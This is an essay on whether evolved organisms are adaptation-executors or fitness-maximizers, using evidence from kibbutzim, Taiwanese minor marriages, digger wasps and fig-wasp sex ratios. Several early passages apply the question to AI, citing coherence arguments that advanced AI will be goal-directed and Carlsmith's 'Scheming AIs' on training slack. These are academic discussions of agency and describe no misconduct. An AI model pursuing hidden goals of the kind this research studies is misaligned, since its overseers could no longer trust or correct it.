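# Adaptation-executors and fitness-maximizers: does strong selection produce clear-cut agents?

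## What the distinction says and what it is asked to show

An adaptation-executor is an organism that runs the mechanisms it inherited, whether or not they now help it reproduce. A fitness-maximizer is an organism that chooses, in each situation, whatever would most increase its reproductive success. The distinction arose in the early 1990s in evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection. Evolutionary psychologists first used it to correct biologists who explained people's current behaviour by how it helps them leave descendants now. People have since also used it to ask what kind of agent a powerful optimization process tends to produce. Natural selection has been running for more than three billion years, yet the organisms it produced do not seem to have reproduction as their goal. People disagree about whether this is true of strong selection in general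 or only of the selection that happened on Earth.

### Selection, fitness and adaptation

Natural selection needs reproduction, inheritance and an occasional random change in what offspring inherit. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) describes it as a system of feedback. Organisms produce offspring with the same design as their own, but occasionally an offspring's design is altered. Most alterations interfere with the long sequence of steps that reproduction requires, so the altered designs die out. A few raise a design's average success in reproducing itself, and over generations such a design can displace every alternative in the population. The cycle then repeats from the new design, without foresight. Chance can also spread a useless change through a whole species, but such accidents do not produce organs as complex as an eye.

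Fitness is the expected success of a heritable design in leaving copies of itself. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) stresses that fitness belongs to the design and not to the individual, so the number of offspring one animal happens to have is not its fitness, and that selection is differential reproduction caused by differences in design. A bird killed by lightning before its first nest may have had the same design as its neighbour with twelve chicks. A design can also spread by leading its bearer to help relatives, since they are more likely than strangers to carry it. Inclusive fitness counts these effects along with the bearer's own reproduction.

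An adaptation is a heritable mechanism that exists because it promoted its own spread in past environments. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) require that the mechanism recur across generations, developing each time from genetic instructions and stable features of the environment. Its genetic basis must also have become established because the mechanism dealt with a recurring problem in a way that spread better than the alternatives in the population at the time, though it need not have been the best conceivable design. Winning the lottery or irrigating fields might help somebody raise a large family, but neither is an adaptation.

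### Two feedback processes that look alike

Tooby and Cosmides were answering biologists who treated present behaviour as an attempt at present reproduction. Austin Hughes argued in 1987 that any biological explanation of a widespread behaviour lies in what it currently contributes to inclusive fitness. A year later, Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of social life within a species might come from a single underlying rule, something like rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible.

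Tooby and Cosmides replied in 1990 that this view merges two processes that happen to resemble each other. Selection is a feedback process that runs over generations and changes which designs are common. Some psychological mechanisms are also feedback processes. They represent a state of the world, such as a comfortable body temperature, and regulate behaviour until that state comes about, but the state they represent need not be fitness. Tooby and Cosmides call it a "seductive error" to treat the two levels as one and conclude that organisms must be striving for fitness because evolution pushes designs toward it.

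Tooby and Cosmides gave the distinction its best-known wording in 1992: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." They argue that selection cannot respond to one organism in one situation and adjust its behaviour to suit. Selection built mechanisms in the past, and those mechanisms produce behaviour in the present. They allow that some of these mechanisms seek goals, but the goals are likely to be ones such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". Their example is Susan, who salts her eggs. One can ask how salting eggs increases her fitness, or one can ask what salt-preference mechanism humans have and how it once suited the body's need for salt and the availability of salt. They think only the second question is productive. A mechanism can even work exactly as designed without helping its bearer reproduce, as with unrelated children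 who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim and later felt no sexual interest in one another.

A chess program maximizes the value of its position by executing instructions, so one could object that organisms maximize fitness by executing adaptations in the same way. Whether they do depends on what the mechanism computes. The chess program scores positions and selects moves that raise the score. A taste for salt contains no representation of descendants, so an organism with that taste will seek salt even when doing so reduces the number of descendants it leaves.

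Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, discussed the 1992 sentence in his essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). His main example is the human taste for sugar and fat, which fifty thousand years ago directed people to the scarcest and most important foods. Calories are now cheap in rich countries, but human taste buds have not changed. He observes that nobody deliberately trying to maximize inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. He compares the taste bud to a Phillips-head screwdriver, which will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw because its purpose existed only in the designer's mind.

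The comparison adds to Tooby and Cosmides by separating an adaptation's cause, shape, present consequence and meaning, of which only the shape is in the organism. The cause of a taste bud is a long history of ancestors who liked sugar and reproduced. Yudkowsky describes its shape as a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry, so it makes the organism want more food like the food it just ate, but does not itself fetch any. The consequence today may be weight gain and fewer children. The meaning of eating chocolate is up to the eater.

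The essay is about organisms, but it supplied an argument to one side of a debate about agents in general. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out the other side's view that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, consistently acting to make certain favoured outcomes more likely. The argument is that an agent whose choices are inconsistent does worse by its own standards. DragonGod, a pseudonymous forum writer, answered such arguments in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) by challenging believers in coherent agents to explain why humans and other animals, living in rich environments, are not coherent. A sequel, *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?* (2023), proposes that intelligent systems generally make decisions by executing computations that correlated with past success at whatever the systems were selected for. This describes adaptation-executors,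 with "selection" broadened to include the training of neural networks.

### Telling crisp agency from messy agency

Here, an agent is crisp when the best explanation of its behaviour is one stable goal, which it pursues consistently and by flexible means, including in new situations. It is messy when the best explanation is a collection of context-bound mechanisms with no single goal behind them. One can invent a goal to fit any behaviour; a stone, for example, could be said to have the goal of staying where it is. A goal belongs in the best explanation if it is much shorter than a list of the behaviours and lets us predict what the agent will do next.

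One test is to block the usual route to an end. A clear-cut agent finds another route to the same end, while a habit stops or carries on uselessly. Another test is to separate things that normally go together, such as sweetness and calories, to find out which of them the agent was after.

The hardest observation concerns trade-offs. DragonGod defines strong coherence as choosing, at least approximately, the action with the highest expected value under a single fixed utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every state of the world. Such a function can have many ingredients. Write it as

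U(s) = w₁v₁(s) + w₂v₂(s) + … + wₙvₙ(s),

where each v measures how much of some valued thing, such as food or company, the state s contains, and each w is a fixed weight. An agent that maximizes U cares about n things and is still perfectly crisp. Messiness enters when the weights themselves shift with the context although nothing that the agent values has changed. A hungry animal that takes more risks for a meal does not qualify, since the meal does more for it. A shopper who pays extra for the same loaf because of the music in the shop is a better candidate.

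Repetition gives another handle. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run an AI system many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a system's error that stays the same from run to run, as when it keeps choosing one particular wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so 0 means every error is consistent and 1 means none is. Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal would appear as bias, and behaviour that serves no goal would appear as variance. This is one of the few attempts to measure the difference, but it captures only part of it. A reflex that fires identically every time scores 0 without pursuing anything, and so does a bundle of a hundred such reflexes. Bias is also defined only relative to a target that the experimenter has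 chosen.

People's intuitions are no substitute for such tests. Hägele and colleagues also report a survey, which one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, first published in 2023. One group of people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organizations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. A single ant ranked near the top for coherence and a human near the bottom, and a commenter on DragonGod's sequel wrote a dialogue in which the two argue about it. The human points out that the ant would stop feeding its queen as soon as somebody moved it elsewhere. That seems right, and it suggests that people rated the ant as coherent because its behaviour is simple. Such behaviour does little to meet a definition that requires flexible means.

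### Failing to pursue fitness and failing to pursue one goal

Somebody who eats the cookie is not maximizing fitness, but they may still have a single goal. An animal could organize its whole life around sugar, planning for it, giving up mates for it, and finding new ways to get it in places its ancestors never saw. Such an animal would be a clear-cut agent but a very poor fitness-maximizer. An organism with no single goal cannot have fitness as its single goal, but the converse does not hold.

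Much of the popular evidence shows only a failure to pursue fitness. Tooby and Cosmides list dozens of modern activities, among them gambling, recreational drugs, romance novels and "doing evolutionary biology", that do nothing for reproduction compared with what people could be doing instead. The list is strong evidence against a general drive to reproduce, but it doesn't show how the drives behind those activities combine. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* has the same gap. In it, DragonGod argues that fear, play, friendship and love all once served fitness, that mammals now value them for their own sake, and that this is strong evidence against agents with fixed goals. It is strong evidence that fitness is not the goal, but showing that the agents are messy would also require showing that no fixed set of weights covers those four values. DragonGod does say, in reply to a commenter, that the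 weights vary with context, but as part of a theory about how learning creates values, not as a measured result.

A messy agent can still pursue goals. Scott Alexander, in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, describes evolution as first installing fixed behaviours, such as growing toward light, and later drives such as hunger, which animals work out for themselves how to satisfy. No gene specifies opening the fridge for a slice of Swiss cheese, for example. Hunger can therefore look quite clear-cut within its own range, but it is uncertain whether anything unifies it with the animal's other drives.

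### Four explanations and what each predicts

If organisms are messy and do not pursue fitness, there are at least four possible explanations. They lead to different predictions about the effect of changing the selection or the creature.

One claim based on the distinction is that messiness survives strong selection. DragonGod holds that search processes such as evolution build contextual values, and that more selection pressure does not turn these into one fixed goal. A commenter replied that parts of a mind that happen to cooperate will achieve their goals more efficiently than parts that work against each other, so a small amount of coherence should grow, and that humans already look more coherent than other animals. DragonGod disputed the comparison with animals, and neither had data to settle it.

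Another explanation is that selection was too weak. The strength of selection is how much heritable differences in design affect the number of copies left behind, compared with chance. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "slack" for how far a selection or training process lets performance fall short of the best, and judges that evolution left humans quite a lot of it. He suggests that one can imagine much longer selection producing creatures that optimize their inclusive fitness much more actively. A commenter on DragonGod's earlier post thought that another million years or two of adapting to industrial society might be enough, given more reliable brains. The selection pressure might also grow as more agents become coherent. According to *Agency and Coherence*, an incoherent agent in lifeless surroundings meets situations that exploit its inconsistencies only by chance, whereas coherent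 rivals would seek out those inconsistencies and exploit them.

Carlsmith points out that if a trainee is rewarded for collecting gold coins and never meets any other gold object, a trainee that wants gold things in general will do just as well as one that wants gold coins, however strong the selection. Any test of this explanation therefore has to distinguish the strength of selection from the variety of conditions. Very strong selection in uniform conditions could produce a clear-cut agent whose goal is not fitness.

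Perhaps, instead, selection was too indirect. As Tooby and Cosmides argued, it acts on a recipe for building and teaching a mind, not on the mind's individual decisions. On this account, more pressure on the recipe would improve the recipe but leave the decisions about as messy as before. Pressure on the decisions themselves could make them less messy.

The last explanation is that executing adaptations is the best design available to a bounded agent, one with limited knowledge, memory or capacity to plan, so messiness is not a defect. An agent can't observe its future fitness when it makes a choice, so Tooby and Cosmides conclude that even planning must aim at cues that went along with fitness in the past. They also argue that an all-purpose fitness-maximizer is an incoherent idea, because across all possible environments any cue could accompany any outcome, so no cue would carry information.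 This argument rules out a maximizer that works in every possible environment, but it leaves open how general a maximizer could be in the environments real animals live in, which are fairly like their ancestors'.

| Explanation | If selection were stronger | If selection were more direct | If the creatures were more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messiness survives strong selection | More success, still messy | Still messy | Still messy |
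| Selection was too weak | Crisper, and aimed at fitness if conditions vary enough | Little change unless the pressure also rises | Little change without more pressure |
| Selection was too indirect | A better recipe, decisions still messy | Crisper | Little change, or more ways to depart from fitness |
| Executors are the best design for bounded agents | Better-tuned executors | Better-tuned executors | Crisper as knowledge and planning improve |

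Stronger selection alone cannot distinguish all four explanations, because three of them predict that the mess will remain. Only the bounded-agent explanation makes capability the deciding factor, and only the indirectness explanation predicts a large effect from applying the same selection pressure to decisions instead.

The explanations can both be true, and they may explain different failures. A creature that cannot foresee its descendants has a very good reason to pursue something other than fitness, but that doesn't explain why it should pursue ten substitutes instead of one.

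## How an adaptation produces behaviour without representing fitness

An organism can behave in ways that help it reproduce even though nothing inside it represents reproduction. Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, describe how newborn herring gulls get fed as the result of two small programs. One makes the chick peck when it sees the red dot on the end of its mother's beak, and the other makes the mother regurgitate food into the chick's mouth when it pecks the dot. They add that a silicon robot could run the same programs. The robot would have no genes or offspring, so the programs can't depend on information about either.

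### From a recurring problem to a peck

Fitness explains how the gull's program evolved, but the program doesn't represent fitness. In every generation, chicks hatch hungry and a parent has the food. Suppose that chicks once differed, for genetic reasons, in what they pecked at. Those that pecked at the red dot got more food, and more of them survived to breed. Their wiring became more common until every gull had it, which geneticists call fixation. Each chick now develops that wiring from its genes, in surroundings much like those of its ancestors, and the wiring makes it peck when it sees a red dot.

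The number of descendants mattered at only one step, when some kinds of wiring spread faster than others. Cosmides and Tooby compare the resulting behaviour to digestion. Selection can only rearrange tissues and molecules. It produced teeth, salivary enzymes and an acid-filled stomach, and digestion happens when these parts operate.

A mechanism can spread without working every time. Cosmides and Tooby give the condition in words, and it is easy to write down. Let p be the share of occasions on which the mechanism helps, B the average benefit on those occasions and C the average cost on the others. The mechanism has an advantage over doing nothing if

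pB > (1 − p)C.

If a mechanism succeeds 95% of the time (p = 0.95), it can spread even if a failure reduces fitness by almost nineteen times as much as a success increases it. Mechanisms can therefore misfire even in the environment where they evolved, though a modern environment can make misfires much more frequent. How well a mechanism fits a situation depends on how common the situation was, how long it kept recurring and how much it affected fitness.

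Tooby and Cosmides point out that a gene that has reached fixation is carried by everybody and creates no heritable differences, so comparing the reproductive success of living individuals will not reveal why the gene is there. An individual's genes are settled at conception, before it has met any of the conditions it will live in. It inherits those genes and, if things go well, an environment that still has the features they rely on. A change in the environment can upset this match as thoroughly as a change in the genes.

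Help between relatives comes closer to a calculation of fitness. According to the theory of kin selection, a tendency to help relatives can spread only if

c < rb,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative and r is their degree of relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Cosmides and Tooby hold that any program for helping kin must produce behaviour that respects this inequality, so an animal might well carry something like all three terms. But it cannot inspect another animal's genes. It has to estimate r from a cue such as smell or a shared nest, and b and c from things such as food and danger. If a stranger smells like a sister, the program will treat her as one.

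### Childhood companions and sexual interest

The anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people have an innate aversion to sex with those they have lived with very closely since early childhood. Tooby and Cosmides use his proposal to work through five levels of analysis.

1. General evolutionary theory explains why inbreeding is costly. It exposes harmful recessive genes, which do damage only when a child inherits a copy from each parent, and it can leave offspring more vulnerable to disease.
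2. The history of the species determines how much this mattered and what information was available. Human foragers lived in groups where incest was a real possibility, and children who spent their first years together were usually siblings.
3. The adaptation is a mechanism that registers how long two people lived in intimate contact as small children, and dampens their later sexual interest accordingly.
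4. The present environment supplies the input. On Israeli kibbutzim, which were communal settlements, unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from infancy.
5. The behaviour, a lack of sexual interest between people who grew up this way, follows from the mechanism and its input.

Kinship explains why the mechanism spread, but the mechanism itself responds to time spent together. Tooby and Cosmides call the kibbutz nursery an environmental "mutation" because it changed a regularity the mechanism relied on.

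A researcher who expected present behaviour to serve present fitness would look for ways that avoiding nursery companions as mates increased fitness on a kibbutz. One hypothesis might be that strangers are easier to deceive and so make better mates. Tooby and Cosmides observe that one could go on inventing and testing such hypotheses forever.

### How good is the kibbutz evidence?

The behaviour itself is less certain than their summary suggests. Much of the case rests on the anthropologist Joseph Shepher, who examined 2,769 married couples from 211 kibbutzim in the 1970s and found only 14 in which both partners came from the same peer group. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* reports that eight of these 14 couples had joined the same group only after the age of six, and twelve only after the age of three, so hardly anyone had married a companion from infancy.

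How much this shows depends on how many such marriages chance would produce. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, reports a 1985 reanalysis in which Hartung found the rate close to what chance would produce, given how many other partners were available. People also don't marry many of the people who attract them, so a low marriage rate need not mean a lack of attraction. The sociologist Eran Shor is a party to this dispute, having already gone back to the kibbutzim to ask about attraction directly.

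Shor and Simchai (2009) interviewed 60 people who had grown up in the communal system for that earlier study, *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*. More than half recalled strong or moderate attraction to at least one peer, and almost none recalled aversion. Only three reported a romantic or sexual relationship with a peer. Shor and Simchai use social cohesion to explain why so few acted on their attraction. An affair inside a small group that nobody chose to join could damage the group for everyone.

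Critics objected that people may overstate their feelings to please an interviewer. Shor and Simchai had hidden their hypothesis from the interviewees, and they argued that kibbutz norms would have led people to conceal attraction, not invent it. Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell objected that many of the interviewees had seen as much of their families as of their peers, and read the findings as support for Westermarck. Shor and Simchai (2012) rejected that reading, noting that all their interviewees had lived in the full communal system until at least the age of six. Shor concedes a more serious gap, that nobody asked the interviewees how attractive they had found people outside the group. The interviews are therefore strong evidence against a general aversion, but they can't show whether growing up together reduced attraction.

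Lieberman and Lobel tried to measure that in 2012 with a survey of 49 people from kibbutzim. Men who had lived longer with a female peer found the idea of sex with her less appealing, as Westermarck would predict. Among women, the relationship was reversed. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that the time women had spent living with a sister affected their disgust at incest, but the time they had spent living with a brother did not, which also fits Westermarck's prediction poorly. Both studies were small, so both the odd results and the favourable ones may be noise.

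If Shor and Simchai are right, the kibbutz is a poor example of a kinship mechanism misfiring. It would still not be an example of fitness-maximization, since people who avoid an affair to protect their friendships are not trying to have more descendants.

### Brides who grew up with their husbands

Arranged marriages in northern Taiwan provide far more data, and they bear directly on reproduction. Families there used two forms of marriage. In the "major" form, the couple first met on their wedding day. In the "minor" form, a family adopted a young girl and raised her as a daughter and as their son's future wife. Everybody knew the two were not siblings, but they grew up together as siblings do.

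An evolutionary trap occurs when a rapid change, usually caused by humans, makes a once-reliable cue lead to behaviour that lowers fitness. For example, turtle hatchlings may crawl toward street lamps instead of the sea. Minor marriage looks like an evolutionary trap that people created themselves. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied the records of more than 14,000 Taiwanese marriages. According to Shor and Simchai's summary of his results, minor marriages produced 20% fewer children than major marriages and ended in divorce 2.5 times as often. The younger the girl was at adoption, the fewer children the couple had and the more likely they were to divorce. Both trends were stronger for girls adopted before the age of three.

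Other explanations are possible. Adoption may have been traumatic, and the family may have treated the girl worse than its son, so that she came to resent him. Major marriages also brought more wealth, ceremony and status. Wolf considered and rejected these alternatives. The trend with age counts against the status explanation, because a minor marriage had the same status whatever the bride's age at adoption. It is weaker evidence against bad treatment, because a girl adopted earlier would have endured it for longer.

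Justine McCabe found a similar pattern in a Lebanese village, where some men married their father's brother's daughter after growing up alongside her. These couples had 23% fewer children than other couples and divorced four times as often. But they were first cousins, so the cue of growing up together still partly matched actual kinship, and inbreeding could have reduced the number of surviving children.

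Shor and Simchai reasonably object to both studies that couples who still have quite a number of children are hardly showing aversion. Westermarck's strong claim looks wrong, or at least unproven. The weaker claim that growing up together reduces later attraction fits the Taiwanese figures well, and it is enough for the argument about adaptations.

### Wasps that fight for what they brought

A female digger wasp (*Sphex ichneumoneus*) stocks a burrow with paralysed katydids, a kind of bush cricket, as food for her larva. Sometimes two females stock the same burrow without knowing it. When they meet, they usually fight until one flees, and the winner keeps all the prey. In a 1980 paper, Richard Dawkins and Jane Brockmann found that each wasp fought for a time proportional to the number of katydids she had caught herself, not to the total number in the burrow.

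A *Sphex* wasp that has brought one katydid to a burrow containing six will give up a fight over the burrow sooner than a wasp that has brought three to a burrow containing four, although the first wasp has more to gain by winning. Daniel Bier's *The Concorde Fallacy* (2015), an essay for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, compares the wasps to people who keep funding a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. Bier also relates Dawkins and Brockmann's explanation that *Sphex* seems unable to count the prey in a burrow but can keep track of her own catches, so fighting in proportion to them may be the best she can do with that information.

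The explanation limits what one can conclude from the fights. The wasp's fighting follows her own catch, but a perfect fitness-maximizer with the same senses might fight in the same way, because her own catch would be the only available clue to the total.

A related wasp, *Ammophila campestris*, is more informative. She looks after several burrows at once and inspects each one in the morning to determine how much food to bring that day. When experimenters changed the contents after her inspection, she carried on as before, even though she returned to the burrows during the day. She can assess a burrow, but she doesn't do so in the afternoon. Dawkins suggests that assessment uses a lot of resources, like running a power-hungry instrument. Even a maximizer would skip a check that wasn't worth the resources, so a larger change in plain sight would make a better experiment.

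Scientific American's *Wasps aren't objective when it comes to fighting* describes parasitic wasps that fight harder for a large host, which can feed more offspring, and harder still when they are old and have less time left to breed. These wasps respond to more cues than *Sphex* does, so their behaviour follows fitness more closely. They could do this without representing offspring, because a nervous system can register host size and age directly.

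### Separating the cue from fitness

The test that separates sweetness from calories also works for fitness. In an animal's usual setting, even optimal behaviour could come from either following a cue or pursuing fitness. To tell which, one has to find or create situations where the two would lead to different behaviour. For sexual interest and shared childhoods, there are four combinations.

| Pair | Interest if it follows the cue | Interest if it follows fitness |
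|---|---|---|
| Siblings who grew up together | Low | Low |
| Siblings who grew up apart | Ordinary | Low |
| Unrelated people who grew up together | Low | Ordinary |
| Unrelated people who grew up apart | Ordinary | Ordinary |

Only siblings who grew up apart and unrelated people who grew up together can distinguish the two hypotheses. The couples in Taiwan's minor marriages were unrelated but grew up together, and the outcome of these marriages tends to support the cue hypothesis.

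The organism must also be able to tell that the cue no longer predicts fitness. Otherwise an ignorant maximizer will look like an executor, as may be the case with *Sphex*. Humans are good subjects because they can tell. The Taiwanese spouses knew they were unrelated, and people who use contraception generally know what it does.

An animal can also pass the test by relying on a second cue. According to *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, rodents adjust how helpful or hostile they are even to relatives they grew up apart from. They apparently compare smells or other physical features, so separating kinship from a shared nest is not enough to fool them. Among people in patchwork families, where adults bring together children from different relationships, living together affected sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did. Humans may also use other cues, and *Characteristics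 and risk factors for sibling incest* lists physical resemblance and the sight of one's own mother caring for a newborn. A researcher would have to separate each of these cues from kinship in turn. If an animal kept finding the option that raised its fitness while one cue after another failed, its behaviour would be hard to explain unless it was pursuing fitness.

### Does a chess program only execute instructions?

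The objection that organisms maximize fitness as a chess program maximizes its position can be extended to say that contrasting adaptation-executors with fitness-maximizers confuses two levels. On this view, maximizing expected fitness is *why* organisms behave as they do, and executing adaptations is *how*. Mistakes don't refute this, since even Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had limited foresight and could lose. The use of substitutes doesn't refute it either. Deep Blue ranked most positions by a score that stood in for winning, and pleasure might stand in for fitness in the same way. An organism in a strange environment would then be a maximizer with outdated expectations.

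One can try the cue-separation test on a chess program. Having more pieces is a cue to winning, because the player with more pieces usually wins. If sacrificing the queen would force checkmate in three moves, a program that only collected pieces would keep its queen. A program like Deep Blue would sacrifice it, because its search finds the checkmate and its instructions rank checkmate above any number of pieces. The objection succeeds here, because the program's instructions track the goal even in positions that have never occurred before. If the checkmate is too many moves ahead, the program relies on its cues and may blunder, but only because its search doesn't reach far enough.

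The equivalent in an organism would be a point at which knowledge about reproduction overrode the cues. The couples in the Taiwanese marriages knew they were unrelated, but they still had fewer children. If reduced attraction was the reason, this knowledge did not restore it, and the objection fails.

To predict what the couples would do, one needs to know that the mechanism responds to a shared childhood. Claiming that they maximized the fitness their mechanisms "expected" adds nothing to the prediction, because those expectations would just be whatever past selection had built in, and on that definition every possible behaviour maximizes expected fitness. This is why Cosmides and Tooby say that behaviour matches the mechanisms exactly but matches the strategies that shaped them only approximately.

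Approximate predictions are still useful, and Tooby and Cosmides accept fitness-maximization as an aid to modelling. For example, foraging animals roughly obey the marginal value theorem, a rule for leaving a patch of food once its yield has dropped to the average available elsewhere. A biologist can derive the rule by assuming the animal maximizes its intake, without knowing anything about its brain. Tooby and Cosmides object only to treating the match between prediction and behaviour as the explanation. They compare it to the matching coastlines on either side of the Atlantic, which remained a puzzle until plate tectonics explained them.

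The objection is also much stronger for nearer goals, such as staying warm. Somebody who is cold will put on a coat, move into the sun or switch on an electric heater, which their distant ancestors never had, and will try something else if that fails. That person is pursuing warmth as a goal in the full sense.

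## How closely organisms approach maximum fitness

An organism that follows cues can still come very close to maximizing its fitness if the cues are good. Biologists have measured how close wasps, birds and people come, though they argued for years about whether they should measure this in people.

### The quarrel over counting children

The zoologist Richard Alexander argued in 1979 that human customs mostly serve inclusive fitness, and some anthropologists tested this. Laura Betzig and Paul Turke reported in 1985 that chiefs and richer men on Ifaluk, a coral atoll in Micronesia, had more children than other men. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined results from 33 nonindustrial societies in 2016 and found a correlation of 0.19 between a man's status and his reproductive success. Alexander would have expected a positive correlation, but status accounts for less than 4% of the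 variation in men's reproductive success.

Symons thought these researchers were asking the wrong question, and so did Tooby and Cosmides, who called the research the "correspondence program" and contrasted it with their own search for mechanisms. On their view, a high number of children needs explaining and doesn't itself explain the behaviour, and a low number doesn't show that the behaviour isn't produced by an adaptation.

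On the other side, Tim Caro and Monique Borgerhoff Mulder argued in 1987 that a claim about reproductive benefits today is easier to defend than a claim about past selection (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*). Researchers can count the children people have now, but they have no such counts for people who lived 100,000 years ago.

Researchers in human behavioural ecology, which grew out of this early work, still model people as fitness-maximizers. In *From fitness to utility*, Sterelny gives the example of food taboos, which look wasteful but may be sensible once a researcher knows what options people had and the disadvantages of each. Sterelny also sets out a defence of similar models in economics, and it works for fitness models too. According to this defence, people may be "bundles of kludges" inside and still act much like ideal reasoners in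 the situations they face most often.

Tooby and Cosmides have the better argument about how to explain a behaviour. But their opponents were the ones measuring the gap between what organisms do and what would maximize their fitness, and we need to know that gap to judge how close selection has brought organisms to the maximum.

### How many sons a wasp should have

The best measurements come from sex ratios, because the theory predicts a specific number, which for most species is one half. If sons are scarce, each son will on average have more matings than each daughter, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the advantage disappears. Hamilton (1967) noticed that this argument depends on males competing for mates across the whole population. In many insects, males compete only with the males they grew up with, who may be their brothers.

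Suppose that n mated females lay equal numbers of eggs in one patch of food, that their offspring mate there, and that only the daughters then leave. If one mother produces a fraction x of sons and each of the others produces a fraction y, her success is proportional to

W = (1 − x) + x · [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)] / [x + (n − 1)y].

The first term counts her daughters. The second counts the females her sons mate with, which is the number of her sons multiplied by the number of females per male in the patch. To find the fraction that no mother can improve on when the others use it too, one differentiates W with respect to x, sets the result to zero and puts x = y. The answer is

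x* = (n − 1)/2n.

Two mothers should each produce 25% sons, and ten mothers should each produce 45%. The fraction approaches 50% as the number of mothers grows. For a single mother the formula gives zero, which Hamilton took to mean just enough sons to fertilize all her daughters, since any more would only compete with their brothers. He listed insects and mites that come close to this, including the mite *Acarophenax tribolii*, which typically has one son and 14 daughters. The son mates with his sisters inside their mother's body.

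Hamilton's fraction needs a correction for wasps because they are haplodiploid. Fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons, so a mother can control the sex of an egg by releasing or withholding sperm. When brothers and sisters mate, the inbreeding makes mothers more closely related to their daughters than to their sons, which favours still more daughters. Taylor and Bulmer (1980) derived the equilibrium for both diploid and haplodiploid species in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*. If every patch has n mothers, the correction multiplies Hamilton's fraction by (4n − 2)/(4n − 1). This lowers the predicted proportion of sons from 25% to 21.4% for two mothers, and from 45% to 43.8% for ten.

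### What the wasps do

John Werren tested a harder version of the prediction in 1980 with *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae. Sometimes a second female lays on a pupa that another has already used, and her best fraction of sons then depends on how many eggs she adds. For example, if the first female left 3 sons and 27 daughters, and we ignore the correction for inbreeding, a second female who adds 30 eggs does best with 6 or 7 sons. If she adds 6 eggs, she does best with 4 sons, and if she adds 3, with all sons, because they can mate with the first female's many daughters. Werren found that second females with small broods laid mostly sons, and that the proportion of sons fell as their share of the eggs rose, roughly along the predicted curve.

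Later researchers tested situations that Hamilton had not considered. Shuker, Pen and colleagues (2005), in *Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition*, predicted the sex ratios a *Nasonia* female should produce when a patch has two pupae and another female has already laid eggs on one of them. Sons from the earlier brood will still be around when the later brood emerges, so the predicted sex ratio differs between the two pupae. The wasps' sex ratios differed in the predicted directions.

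The agreement is weaker in the exact numbers. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, brought together 36 data sets on 25 species of fig wasp, whose females crawl into a fig and lay their eggs in the flowers inside. The proportion of sons nearly always rose with the number of mothers, as Hamilton's theory predicts, but it didn't rise enough. On average, it was 0.015 below the prediction with two mothers in the fig and 0.043 below with three. Of the 20 species with data on three mothers, 17 fell below the prediction.

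Fig wasps lose little fitness through errors in their sex ratios compared with what they gain by getting the ratio roughly right. In a population where everyone produced equal numbers of sons and daughters, a female alone in a fig would raise her fitness by 80% if she cut her sons to one in ten. Greeff and Newman (2010) found that large broods in one fig wasp species contained too few sons, but this typically reduced fitness by only about 1%.

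A fitness loss of 1% is still far larger than should persist under selection. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that fig wasp populations are large enough for selection to remove a sex ratio that reduces fitness by one part in ten thousand, if conditions stay constant and the genetics are simple, but neither assumption is likely to hold. The best number of sons changes with the number of eggs the other mother lays, which varies from fig to fig. Researchers also count adults, so larval deaths may account for some of the apparent error. In one species, about 23% of male larvae died, compared with less than 7% of female larvae.

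Averages can also make a population look better adapted than its members are. If half the mothers produced too many sons and half too few, the average sex ratio could still be optimal. Pannebakker, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis*, bred 25 inbred lines of *Nasonia* and found that genetic differences between the lines accounted for about 11% of the variation in sex ratio among lone females. The lines can't all have the best genes for the same situation, so selection hasn't fully optimized the sex ratio even in this famous example.

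### A short rule that nearly gets it right

The wasps' success seems to come from a simple laying order rather than from working out their prospects of having grandchildren. Experimenters who killed fig wasps partway through laying, with hot water, ether or poison, found that the females lay most of their sons first and then mostly daughters.

In an invented species, each mother lays exactly 20 sons before any daughters, and each fig has room for 180 eggs, split equally among the mothers that lay in it.

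| Mothers in the fig | Best fraction of sons | Fraction from the "20 sons first" rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just enough to mate with all the daughters | 11% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 22% |
| 3 | 30.3% | 33% |
| 10 | 43.8% | 100% |

With up to three mothers, the rule produces a sex ratio very close to the calculated optimum without requiring females to count each other, because crowding stops each female before she has laid all her daughters. With ten mothers it fails completely, because each runs out of room while she is still laying sons. Real fig wasps also produce a majority of sons when experimenters crowd an unnatural number of females into a fig, although that is never the best choice for any number of mothers. The rule can't fully explain how real wasps behave, since many species also lay extra sons when other females are present, and real broods tend to have too few sons where the invented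 rule tends to produce too many.

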